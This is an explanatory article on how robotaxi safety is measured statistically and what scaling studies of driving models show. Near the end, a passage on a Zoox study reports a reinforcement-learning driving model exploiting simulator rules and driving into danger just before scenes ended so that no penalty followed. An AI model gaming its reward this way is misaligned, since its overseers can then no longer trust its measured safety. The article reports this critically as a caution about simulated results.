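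Waymo corrects for under-reporting by adding the crashes that people fail to report to the human total, whereas IIHS removed from the robotaxi total the crashes that people wouldn't have reported. In the full study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), researchers read the written account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have gone to the police. They counted a crash if an airbag had deployed, for example, but not if somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. They kept 22% of 736 public-road crashes involving several companies' automated cars. Of the crashes they kept, 89 involved Waymo's cars, and 64 of those happened with no driver.

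Waymo had 64 crashes against about 203 expected, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 76% fewer crashes, or 0.4 to 0.6 of a nine. The interval doesn't account for mistakes in the researchers' judgement. If a looser reading had doubled the number of reportable Waymo crashes, the reduction would have been 37%.

IIHS and Waymo agree closely on injuries. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, and the hub gives 82% over a longer period. They agree less well city by city:

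| City | Waymo's hub: injury crashes, to June 2026 | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

The columns count different crashes over different years, so their estimates needn't match. Waymo began limited operation in Austin only in 2024, and IIHS warns that its sample there is small. The discrepancy in San Francisco is harder to dismiss, because that city contributes most to Waymo's overall result and has the largest difference between the two estimates of any city with a large sample.

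Both sources suggest that other drivers cause much of the remaining risk. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. The front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. A better driving model can avoid some of those rear impacts by braking more gently or moving aside, but it can't make the driver behind pay attention.

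Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions* describes the only crash that Waymo had classified as causing a serious injury by June 2024. A driver fleeing into San Francisco sideswiped two vehicles at a junction, one of them a Waymo robotaxi, then mounted the pavement and hit two pedestrians. The crash counts in Waymo's record as if the robotaxi had caused it. This is fair because the human benchmark also includes blameless drivers, but it means that Waymo's crash rate depends on other road users' behaviour as well as how well its robotaxis drive.

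IIHS is less satisfied with the crash data than with the cars. Its president, David Harkey, said the present reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Companies must report crashes but not mileage, so the study couldn't calculate crash rates for Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, or Amazon's Zoox. It found 50 police-reportable crashes by Cruise and ten by Zoox. In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) complained that duplicate records contradict one another and that companies black out whole narratives. It asked NHTSA to require companies to report monthly mileage by location. Teoh and colleagues call their method, which depends on people reading every narrative, "unsustainable" as the fleets grow.

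### What Tesla's zero shows

Tesla published its first safety report on driverless robotaxis in October 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*, the fleet drove 3.1 million miles without a driver between 22 January and 18 October, with no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla estimates that over the same distance human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 crashes with an airbag deployment and slightly more than 0.5 collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist.

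A run with no failures still puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate. If the true average number of failures over some distance is *m*, the chance of seeing none is e^(−*m*), which falls to 5% when *m* is about 3. After such a run, one can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 divided by the distance. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For Tesla, it gives a limit of about one injury crash per million miles, a third of the rate in Tesla's benchmark.

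If the benchmark is right, Tesla's driverless cars have at least 67% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, a gain of about half a nine or more. Cars as dangerous as the benchmark would have had only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of having no injury crashes. The airbag result is weaker, because the rule of three establishes only that deployments are at least 27% less frequent. The report provides almost no evidence about pedestrians and cyclists, since average human drivers would have had a nearly 60% chance of hitting none over that distance. It provides even less about deaths, since human driving at the national rate would cause about 0.03 deaths in 3.1 million miles.

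We also can't tell from Tesla's zero injury crashes whether its cars are more or less safe than Waymo's. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet driving 3.1 million miles would have about two on average, and about one time in eight it would have none.

The benchmark Tesla built works out to 2.9 injury crashes per million miles. That is close to the 3.25 Waymo uses for Austin, where Tesla's cars drove two-thirds of their miles, but about three times the national police-reported rate. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three injury crashes over the same distance, with a 1 in 18 chance of having none. The strength of Tesla's result therefore depends heavily on the choice of benchmark.

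The report also leaves out the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla, unlike Waymo, still has to keep a safety driver in the car. That is reasonable in an account of driverless miles, but the excluded driving is part of the same programme and has a worse record. In February, Fortune (2026) reported an estimate by the news site Electrek that Tesla's robotaxis had crashed about 14 times in 800,000 paid miles, or once every 57,000 miles. Electrek said this was nearly four times as often as Tesla says human drivers crash.

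This comparison is unfair to Tesla because it counts minor crashes that few people would report to the police. Fortune's list includes a collision with a lorry at 4 mph and two crashes in which the car backed into an object at 1 or 2 mph. IIHS found that 22% of crashes across other fleets were police-reportable. If the same share held for Tesla, about three of its 14 crashes would be reportable, or roughly four per million miles, which is about the rate IIHS gives for human drivers. This is a crude estimate from a handful of crashes, but it suggests that the early fleet was neither four times worse than human drivers nor clearly better.

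Company announcements can leave it unclear which failures and which miles they count. In July, Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* quoted Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that any reported incidents involved others hitting stationary Teslas. A count of "notable" incidents can't be compared with a human rate. In December, Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* noted that it was unclear whether the total included supervised driving. NHTSA is also looking into reports that Tesla's robotaxis exceeded speed limits near schools. None of those episodes caused a crash, so they wouldn't change a count of zero notable incidents.

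Tesla makes a much larger claim for Full Self-Driving (FSD), the supervised system it sells to car owners. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026), repeats the claim that FSD has covered more than 16 billion kilometres (10 billion miles) and is seven times safer than a human driver. That would be a gain of 0.85 of a nine, more than Waymo's gain on injuries. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large over that distance.

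Tesla compares FSD's crash rate with a US average that it says it builds from federal mileage statistics and NHTSA's samples of reported crashes. That average covers cars of all ages and all kinds of drivers, but Tesla owners drive fairly new cars and choose when to switch FSD on. If they use it mainly on easy roads, its crash rate will be low regardless of how well it drives. A human driver also supervises FSD, so ten billion miles of it are weaker evidence about driverless reliability than a few million miles with no one in the driver's seat.

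### How far the miles go towards proof on deaths

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to prove they were safe. The US death rate at the time was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

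Measuring a fleet's death rate more precisely takes far more driving. To estimate the rate to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive until about 96 deaths had occurred, because the relative error of a count falls in proportion to the square root of the count. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it was safer, which would take their hundred cars 500 years.

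The first threshold, 275 million miles without a death, seemed remote in 2016. Waymo's driverless cars have now covered almost that distance, 271.3 million miles, but they have been involved in at least two fatal crashes. Other road users set off both. In January 2025, a speeding car hit stopped traffic in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and was then hit by another vehicle.

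Each fatal crash increases the mileage needed to show that a system is as safe as human drivers. With two fatal crashes instead of none, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 6.3. If those two are the only ones, one can be 95% confident only that Waymo's rate is below 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human death rate. To lower that limit to the human rate, Waymo would have to reach about 570 million miles without another fatal crash. At 4 million miles a week, that would take until late 2027.

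The best estimate from two fatal crashes is 0.7 per 100 million miles, below the human rate of 1.1 deaths. A matching human count of vehicles in fatal crashes would be somewhat higher than the count of deaths, so the comparison is slightly unfavorable to Waymo. Even so, the record doesn't support the tenfold reduction suggested earlier as a stricter target. If fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars were ten times rarer than human-driving deaths, the chance of two or more by now would have been about 4%.

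The answer changes if one counts only deaths that the automated car causes, as Mobileye does in its target. On the accounts above, Waymo's cars have caused none in 271 million miles, and the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate at 1.1 per 100 million miles. Someone would still have to decide which deaths the car caused, and Waymo avoids assigning fault on its hub because it regards that as a legal question.

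Waymo claims no result on deaths because it says it hasn't driven far enough for statistical significance, so it reports them only together with serious injuries. Its injury rate is already known to within about 15%, because it is based on 183 crashes. Precision depends on the number of failures, so more miles help only by producing more of them. If more compute added a nine of reliability, failures would be a tenth as frequent, and measuring the new rate equally well would take ten times as many miles. At Waymo's present rate of one serious crash per 90 million miles, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.7 billion miles, or about 42 years at the fleet's March 2026 pace.

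### Rates that testing cannot show

This kind of proof is impractical for the strictest target in the previous section, 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. Mobileye's minimum is a billion hours of driving, which the rule of three raises to three billion at 95% confidence. Waymo's fleet would need more than 400 years to drive that many hours.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli had reached the same conclusion about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also examined *reliability growth models*, in which engineers record how the time between failures lengthens as they fix faults, fit a curve to it and extend the curve into the future. Butler and Finelli found that these models still require excessive testing when the target failure rate is this low.

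Redundancy is the other way around this problem. If two programs each fail once in 30,000 hours and their failures are independent, both should fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But in experiments where separate teams wrote programs for the same task, the programs often failed on the same inputs. Showing that two programs fail together no more often than chance predicts would take about as much testing as a single program with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The same difficulty affects any argument that multiplies the failure rates of cameras and radar.

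In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini show that if a system has run for *t* hours without failing, and there is no other evidence about its reliability, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is about *t* / (*t* + *s*). With no other evidence, the same formula applied to miles would give Tesla, after 3.1 million miles without an injury, an even chance of another 3.1 million without one, but only a 1 in 11 chance of another 31 million.

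Engineers usually have other evidence, from checking the design, running simulations and watching earlier versions drive. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results, but it needs a *prior*, a full statement of how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the test. Nobody can honestly supply that much detail, and an optimistic prior can determine the result in advance.

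Xingyu Zhao and colleagues offer a partial solution in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). In their version of *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor makes only a limited claim, such as being 90% sure that the failure rate is below some level. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with this claim leads to the least favourable conclusion.

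The arithmetic is simple when there have been no failures. Suppose the aim is to be 95% confident that a fleet's death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles, and the limited claim is that it is at least ten times lower. The least favourable prior puts all the belief in the claim at exactly ten times lower, and all the doubt just above the human rate. The miles needed without a death then depend on how confident the assessor was beforehand:

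| Confidence before the test that the fleet is ten times safer | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 520 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 75 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Good earlier evidence can therefore save a lot of driving. In the last row, an assessor who is already 95% sure needs no road test, so much of the proof has to come from whatever made the assessor sure. Verification and simulation can support a claim of 90%, but somebody has to show that they do. The method is still useful because it makes the assumption explicit, so a sceptic can put in a lower number and see how many more miles are needed.

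### The car that drove the miles is not the car on sale

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same throughout the test, but developers keep retraining driverless cars' networks and changing the software around them. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles strictly apply to one version, and if every update restarted the count, no developer could ever finish.

Waymo's hub pools the miles driven on all software releases since the service began. The company says splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, and that safety researchers routinely pool different versions of features such as automatic emergency braking. Recent software counts most in the average because the fleet has grown so fast. But if updates have improved the software, the average will still understate how well the newest version performs. It can also hide a new defect for some time.

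Six weeks of driving can be enough to show that a single release has a lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers. The fleet drives 24 million miles in that time, and human drivers would have about five serious crashes over that distance at the benchmark rate. A release that was equally dangerous would have less than a 1% chance of having none, so a record of zero would be strong evidence that the release is safer on this measure.

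Showing that one version is safer than another is much harder. If a new model halves Waymo's rate of injury crashes, the old and new versions would each have to drive about 70 million miles, which would take about four months, to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% level. For serious crashes, each would need over 4 billion miles, or about 20 years. A developer that trains a model with ten times the compute will replace it long before driving data can show how the extra compute affected serious crashes.

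Developers therefore have to argue that an update hasn't made the car worse, so that the earlier evidence still applies. Waymo says it tests each release against acceptance criteria before putting it on the road. The crash record then provides a later check on whether those criteria were good enough. To study the same problem, Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's reports of test drivers taking over. They found that the models could help to plan tests, provided that somebody kept checking the forecasts against what happened next. Takeovers are frequent enough for such checks, but fatal crashes are too rare.

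### Testing by miles and testing by scenarios

Most miles on the road teach an assessor very little, because nothing happens in them. *Scenario-based testing* skips them. Engineers list the situations that could be dangerous, run the car through many versions of each one in a simulator or on a test track, and weight the results by how often each situation arises:

crashes per mile = sum over situations of (occurrences per mile × chance of a crash in each)

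Suppose a car travelling the wrong way appears once in 10 million miles. Waymo's whole record would contain about 27 such encounters. A simulator can quickly run 10,000, as many as a car would meet in 100 billion miles on the road. If the simulated car crashes in three of the 10,000, this situation adds 3 × 10⁻¹¹ crashes per mile to the overall crash rate. Engineers can also rerun the same 10,000 cases after every update, so simulation is much better than road miles for comparing two versions of the software.

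Waymo researchers reconstructed, in simulation, fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the Waymo software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

Those results are encouraging evidence that software can avoid human mistakes, but the sample consists of reconstructed crashes in which people failed. A sober driver who keeps to the speed limit would avoid many of these crashes. The sample contains none of the situations that people handle without thinking but a neural network might get wrong, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, so it can't show how often the software makes mistakes of its own.

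Each term in the sum also has to be right. The estimate of how often a situation occurs must come from real driving, and the simulated road users have to react as real ones would. If the simulator makes other drivers brake too readily, every crash probability comes out too low. Running more simulations reduces the random error in the estimates but does not correct this bias.

The list of situations may also be incomplete, and a simulator can't test a situation that nobody has thought to include. Road driving can reveal missing situations, but it is as slow as any other test that depends on accumulating miles. Even if Waymo's cars had driven all 271.3 million miles without a serious crash in an unlisted situation, the rule of three would still put the upper limit at 1.1 such crashes per 100 million miles.

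## What experiments on scaling driving models have found

Road miles accumulate too slowly to compare one model with the next, so researchers who study scaling use recorded driving and simulators, which let them train dozens of models and give them all the same test. They have found fairly consistently that models trained on more driving, with more compute, better predict what human drivers do. There is less evidence that such models also fail less often when they control the car, and nearly all of it comes from simulation.

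### Waymo's search for the best model size

In 2025, researchers at Waymo trained driving models on about 500,000 hours of recorded driving, which Waymo describes as significantly more than any earlier scaling study of self-driving used. The models were transformers, the type of network used in modern language models. Each one received a simplified description of the scene, including the roads and the road users, and predicted what the road users would do one short step at a time, much as a language model predicts the next word.

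The researchers measured the error with *cross-entropy loss*. If a model gives probability *p* to the action that a road user took, its loss on that prediction is −ln(*p*). The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 3.0 for a probability of 5%. Training lowers the average loss over all predictions.

How much a given amount of compute lowers the loss depends on how the developer divides it between model size and training examples. A larger model needs more arithmetic for each example, so on a fixed budget it can train on fewer examples. The researchers trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million *parameters* (the numbers that training adjusts). They used seven compute budgets, the largest more than a hundred times the smallest, and tried many model sizes at each. At every budget, the smallest models lacked capacity and the largest saw too few examples, so the loss was lowest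 at a size in between. The researchers found this minimum by fitting a parabola to the results.

A standard formula describes this trade-off:

loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training examples, and *E* is the floor. The second term is the error from using too small a model, and the third is the error from using too few examples. If compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, the best way to use more of it is to increase *N* and *D* so that both terms shrink at the same rate. The error above the floor then falls as compute^(−*αβ*/(*α*+*β*)).

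That exponent is always smaller than either *α* or *β*. If both were 0.3, for example, the exponent for compute would be 0.15. So an exponent measured by adding data alone will usually look better than one measured against compute, and the two aren't directly comparable.

Waymo's researchers found that the best model size grew as compute^0.63 and the best number of examples as compute^0.44, with margins of error of 0.08 and 0.06. At those rates, a developer with ten times the compute would do best with a model about 4.3 times larger, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. If compute is proportional to model size times the number of examples, the two exponents should add up to one. Their sum is 1.07, which differs from one by less than the margins of error allow.

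The best driving models were also about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same compute. The researchers suspect that driving requires less stored knowledge than language and more spatial reasoning. They also note that most of the recordings show uneventful driving, such as going straight. If the best model for a large training budget is still small enough to run on board, the developer may not need to distil it.

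Needing more data could be an obstacle, but perhaps less of one for Waymo than for others. At an average of 20 miles an hour, its fleet, which covers 4 million miles a week, records 500,000 hours of driving in under three weeks. Because those cars drive themselves, the only human driving in the recordings is by people in other vehicles nearby.

To measure how useful observations of other road users are for training, the researchers trained models without the Waymo car's own path and then tested how well they predicted it. The models did reasonably well and improved with compute at a similar rate. Ten miles of observing other road users helped as much as two or three miles of the car's own recorded driving. However, the same type of car collected all the data, so footage from other sources might be less useful.

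### A curve with a floor

As compute increased, the lowest loss at each budget fell roughly as a power law. A power law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales, but Waymo's points curved. Adding a minimum loss to the formula made it fit significantly better.

The error floor in this study could come from the unpredictability of traffic, but it could also come from the experiment. The researchers mainly suspect the limited dataset, overlapping training examples, and the basic description of the scene that the models received. A developer could improve all three. For instance, a richer description might include the fact that a pedestrian is looking at her phone, which would make her next step easier to predict. The floor is therefore a poor guide to the lowest error that any driving model could reach.

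A failure curve with a floor and one without can look alike over a small range of compute but give different forecasts beyond it. Suppose a model fails 100 test scenes, and a hundredfold increase in compute cuts this to 63. These results fit a pure power law with an exponent of 0.1, but they also fit a curve with a floor of 50 failures and an exponent of 0.29. At ten times the original compute, the first curve gives 79 failures and the second gives 76, a difference that ordinary noise could hide. At a million times the original compute, the first gives 25 failures and the second gives 51.

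Waymo's range was just over two orders of magnitude, about the same as in this example, while the study of language models by Kaplan and colleagues covered seven.

The loss also fell faster when the models predicted the behaviour of the Waymo car, which a person was driving, than when they predicted that of other vehicles. The car has exact data on its own position and speed, but it has to estimate everybody else's from its sensors. Avoiding a crash often depends on predicting what other drivers will do, so an exponent for the car's own path may overstate how fast the harder part of the task improves.

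The researchers also checked whether a lower loss meant more accurate paths. They had each model generate 64 possible futures for a scene, grouped these into 12 typical paths, and measured how far those were from what happened. One score used only the closest path, and another averaged all 12, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. Both scores improved with compute. The researchers again warned that establishing a power law for these scores would take many more orders of magnitude. A parabola fitted the data better than a power law, but they did not expect it to hold up well at higher compute.

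### What counted as a failure when the model drove

Prediction is only part of driving, so Waymo's researchers next put their models in control of a simulated car. They first briefly trained each model further to follow a planned route. This used 10¹⁵ FLOPs per model, at most a thousandth of the original training compute, so differences in the original training should explain most of the differences in the results.

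In the 30-second test scenes, some of the other road users replayed their recorded movements, while others were simulated agents that could react to the car. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 possible paths, and a simple rule chose one:

score = average distance from the other paths − *α* × (progress − average progress)

The car followed the path with the lowest score for a tenth of a second, and then the model generated 128 new paths. Over a full scene, this adds up to 300 decisions and 38,400 paths.

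The first part of the score favours a path that resembles the others, so the rule works like a vote. This protects the car from an occasional absurd path, but it could also discard a good one. If only five of the 128 paths swerve around a hazard and the rest continue ahead, the rule will probably reject the swerve.

The second part rewards progress along the route. The researchers adjusted *α* separately for each model until every model had a similar ratio of scenes in which it went much farther than the human driver to scenes in which it fell well short. Otherwise, cautious and bold models would fail for different reasons, and the comparison would partly measure driving style.

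A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made significantly more or less progress than the human driver had. The number of failed scenes fell as training compute increased, and the researchers again described the fall with a power law plus a floor. This is the most direct evidence that compute improves driving as well as prediction. But the count treats crashes and harmless differences in behaviour the same, so most of the failures may not be crashes. For example, a scene would count as a failure if the human driver stopped to let a lorry pull out and the model safely drove past it, ending up significantly further ahead.

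The floor is just as hard to interpret. Two competent drivers will sometimes make different amounts of progress, so even a perfect driver would fail some of the scenes. If the floor consists only of failures like these, it puts no limit on safety, but if it includes collisions, it may be a serious limit. A single count of all three kinds of failure doesn't show which is the case. The total could also fall steadily while the number of collisions hardly changes.

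The researchers also chose the test scenes for being interesting and varied. That is sensible when comparing models, because most driving is easy and would show little difference between them. But converting the proportion of failed scenes into failures per mile requires knowing how often each kind of scene occurs on the road.

When Waymo announced the work, it said the closed-loop result suggests for the first time that "real-world AV performance can be improved" with more data and compute, and that developers can begin to know this "with certainty". The researchers were more cautious. They wrote that their compute budgets did not cover enough orders of magnitude to establish whether the driving measures follow a power law, and they hoped future studies would find a predictive relation, "if one exists". Their caution seems right because, although the trend is encouraging, the test took place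 in a simulator.

### Whether better prediction means better driving

Robotics researchers disagree about whether improvements in open-loop tests carry over to closed-loop driving. Several groups, including Dauner and colleagues in 2023 and Bouzidi and colleagues in 2025, have found that they often do not, especially for models that learn by imitation. A model can have a smaller distance error than another and still drive worse.

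The Waymo researchers think those comparisons varied too many things at once. Besides their open-loop scores, the models differed in design, size and training objective, any of which could affect how well they drove. When Waymo kept a simple design and changed only the scale, open-loop and closed-loop scores improved together. The researchers concluded that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

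The two findings are compatible. Within one family of models, scale may improve both prediction and driving, so that either score ranks the models correctly. Other changes that lower the prediction error may not improve the driving. For example, training a model to copy how smoothly human drivers brake on an empty road would lower its average distance error without making it better at avoiding a cyclist.

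A proxy that ranks models correctly may also be a poor measure of how much one model improves on another. If a 10% lower loss corresponded to 10% fewer failures among small models, it might correspond to 3% or 30% fewer among large ones. To forecast safety from a proxy, a developer would have to measure this relationship separately for each kind of failure.

### Sampling more paths in the car

A developer can also use more compute while the car is driving, by having the model generate more possible paths before the car chooses one. Waymo's researchers tested this with three models of different sizes. They varied the number of paths from 8 to 1,024, reduced each set to six typical paths, and compared those six with the paths the road users had actually taken.

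Generating more paths made it more likely that one of the six predictions was close to the real outcome, and the six covered a wider range of manoeuvres. A small model that generated many paths could match a larger model that generated few. But each model's improvement levelled off, and beyond a certain point a larger model made better predictions with the same onboard compute.

The probabilities involved in sampling help to explain why. If a model gives a manoeuvre a 2% probability, there is about a 15% chance that at least one of 8 paths will include it. With 128 paths the chance is about 92%, and with 1,024 it is practically certain, so further paths add almost nothing. If the model gives the manoeuvre a probability of one in a million, even 1,024 paths will include it only about once in a thousand attempts. Sampling more paths can therefore bring out manoeuvres the model has learned to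 give a reasonable probability, but it is a very inefficient way to make up for gaps in what the model has learned.

These were open-loop tests, and they scored a model on the best of its six paths, which the car might not have chosen. The tests therefore don't show how much safer a car would be if it sampled more paths. To save compute, the researchers suggest sampling more paths in complicated scenes and fewer on an empty road. They also suggest training small models for longer than is efficient in the data centre, because small models need less compute to run in the car.

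### What more data does

Other groups have concentrated on data. For *DriveGPT*, Huang, Wolff and colleagues (2025) trained models at Cruise on up to 120 million segments of human driving from the United States, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. The models ranged from 1.5 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the largest was about 12 times the size of Waymo's largest. Like Waymo's models, they predicted movements one step at a time.

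The loss fell with the number of training examples along a power law with an exponent of about 0.10. The researchers estimated that cutting their best loss by another 10% would take 350 million more examples, making the training set about four times as large. A 20% cut would take about 1.4 billion more than they had used, making it nearly 13 times as large.

Larger models helped only when there was enough data to train them. With up to 21 million examples, size made almost no difference. With 42 million, performance improved with size up to about 12 million parameters, and with all 120 million, up to about 94 million parameters. Beyond that the results levelled off, and eventually the larger models *overfitted*, learning details of the training examples that did not apply to new ones. Using more compute on the 1.4-billion-parameter model therefore brought no further benefit. Huang and colleagues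 concluded that data was the main bottleneck.

They also found that experiments on small models can favour a design that scales worse. A network that produced the whole path at once beat the step-by-step design among small models, but the step-by-step design was better above about 8 million parameters.

The Cruise researchers measured their model's loss on driving from the same places and conditions as the training data. This is normal practice and a fair test for a service that stays in the cities where it collected its data, but the model may do worse in a new city. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker NVIDIA used recordings from more than ten countries and kept the training and testing regions completely separate.

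Their models went directly from the images of three cameras to a path for the next three seconds. The smallest training set had 16 hours of driving and the largest had 8,192, or 512 times as much. For a model of a given size, compute rose only about 51-fold, because the researchers went through the smallest set 20 times during training but through the largest only twice. Anyone reading the results as a scaling law for compute would have to allow for this difference.

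Lane keeping made up 91.8% of the recorded data, turns 5.2% and lane changes 3%. At that proportion, the 16-hour set would contain less than half an hour of lane changes. The researchers plotted a separate curve for each kind of driving because an average over all of them would mostly reflect lane keeping. They compared two sizes of image network, and with large amounts of data the larger one improved faster on all three kinds of driving.

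Naumann and colleagues withheld the car's past movements from the model. A car usually continues much as it was going a moment ago, so a model given those movements can predict the next three seconds well while making little use of information about the road. Open-loop tests could therefore make a scaling curve look better than the driving it represents. The researchers also ran their models in a closed-loop simulator and measured the mean distance between failures. This is much closer to the failure rate needed for a safety target, although both the distances and the failures are simulated.

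In 2024, Zheng and colleagues described a dataset of 4 million examples from 30,000 hours of driving. They sorted the examples into 23 types of scenario and tested their models in both open and closed loop. Performance improved with the amount of data, following a power law. It also improved considerably when they added examples of unusual situations, so the choice of data can matter as well as the amount.

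Results from Nuro, a self-driving company that began by developing delivery robots, are less encouraging. *ML Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) tested Nuro's behaviour-prediction and perception models separately and fitted curves for both model size and training time. Waymo's researchers, reviewing that work, noted that the open-loop scores improved with scale but the largest models overfitted, and that the Nuro team warned against expecting benefits beyond a certain size. The study's compute stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOPs and the amount of data is undisclosed, so the limit may reflect a shortage of data, as it did at Cruise.

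### Learning from simulated mistakes

All the models described so far learned mainly by copying people. In *Scaling Is All You Need*, Harmel, Paras and colleagues (2023) at Zoox tested whether scale also helps reinforcement learning. They first trained models to imitate expert drivers in San Francisco, then let them practise in a simulator that rewarded progress along the route and penalised speeding and harsh movements. During practice, a collision, leaving the route or running a red light brought a large penalty and ended the scene.

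Each model practised for 2.5 billion steps of a fifth of a second, equivalent to nearly 16 years of continuous driving. The test consisted of 10,000 randomly chosen 10-second segments. A model failed a segment if the car collided with something or left its permitted route. This measure comes closer to measuring crashes than Waymo's does, because it doesn't count driving faster or slower than the human driver as a failure.

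The researchers varied the size of the model and the amount of recorded driving from which they built the practice scenes:

| Model size, parameters | 600 hours of recordings | 2,000 hours | 6,000 hours | GPU hours to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 million | 3.12% failed | 2.27% | 1.38% | 333 to 345 |
| 2.5 million | 1.92% | 1.19% | 1.14% | 805 to 975 |
| 25 million | not tested | 1.35% | 0.88% | 16,118 to 18,476 |

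Training on more recordings reduced the failure rate at every model size and barely increased the training time. For the smallest model, ten times as many hours of recordings cut failures by 56%. With 6,000 hours of recordings, the largest model had 36% fewer failures than the smallest but took 54 times as many GPU hours to train.

The exponent calculated from this table depends on which cells one compares. Along the 6,000-hour column, it is about 0.11. From the smallest model with the least data to the largest model with the most, it is about 0.32, because the developer also used ten times as many recordings. An exponent for "compute" is therefore hard to interpret unless one knows what else increased with it.

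The smaller differences in the table may be chance. A rate of 0.88% means 88 failures in 10,000 segments, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 1.1%. When the researchers repeated one experiment on different numbers of GPUs, the failure rates were 1.28%, 1.25% and 1.45%, and they attributed the differences to noise. So it isn't clear that the largest model was really worse than the medium one with 2,000 hours of recordings, or that the medium one improved when the recordings increased to 6,000 hours. The researchers also kept whichever version of each model had the lowest failure rate on the test segments, which tends to make every figure in the table slightly too low.

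The study's best-known result is that its best model had a failure rate 64% lower than the previous state of the art: 0.88% in the table, against the 2.45% that Lu and colleagues reported earlier in 2023. The two groups used similar tests but different private data, simulators and training methods, so the 64% doesn't measure the effect of scale. Even the smallest Zoox model, trained on 2,000 hours of recordings, had a failure rate of 2.27%, which is below the earlier result.

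Reinforcement learning made a larger difference than model size. The largest model failed 19.85% of the segments before reinforcement learning and 0.88% afterwards. Part of that improvement reflects a poor starting point, since Lu and colleagues had trained an imitation model that failed only 3.64%. Starting with imitation still shortened reinforcement learning considerably. A medium-sized model that had first learned to copy people reached a failure rate of about 2% after 0.5 billion steps. Without imitation, the same model had a failure rate of about 2% after all 2.5 billion steps.

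Taken literally, a failure in 0.88% of 10-second segments is one failure every 19 minutes, and the collision rate of 0.46% is one collision every 36 minutes. Human drivers collide far less often, and the model's real collision rate would probably be lower too. The simulator treats each vehicle as a box that includes its mirrors and sensors, so it can count a near miss as a collision. The other road users also repeat their recorded movements whatever the model does, so if the model slows down where the human driver did not, the car behind may drive into it.

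Making the other road users react wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Harmel and colleagues tried simple rules for this, and the model learned to exploit them. The model also learned to drive into danger just before a scene ended, because the scene would stop before any harm resulted. They fixed this by no longer telling the part of the model that chooses actions how much time was left. More practice makes a model better at earning the reward in the simulator, including through tricks that work only there. A fall in the simulated failure rate is therefore convincing only if somebody checks that the model is not using such tricks.

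The best model also travelled about 20% farther than the human drivers did in the same scenes. Zoox counted this as an advantage, but in Waymo's test, going significantly farther than the human driver is a failure. The failure rates from the two studies therefore can't be compared directly.

### What each study measured

None of these studies measured how the rate of real-world crashes changes with compute. Cruise's researchers came closest to real-world testing by also showing their model driving on real roads, where it changed lanes in dense traffic and gave way to a cyclist. They presented these drives as examples, which show that a model can handle a situation but not how often it fails.

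In 2023, Hu and colleagues studied a different skill, generating video of driving scenes, over the widest range of compute of any of these studies. The video from their model, GAIA-1, kept improving as compute increased by four orders of magnitude.

| Study | Data | Range of scale | What it measured | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 500,000 hours | 0.9 to 118 million parameters; just over two orders of magnitude of compute | Prediction loss, distance error, failed scenes in simulation | All improved with compute; a floor fitted better than a pure power law |
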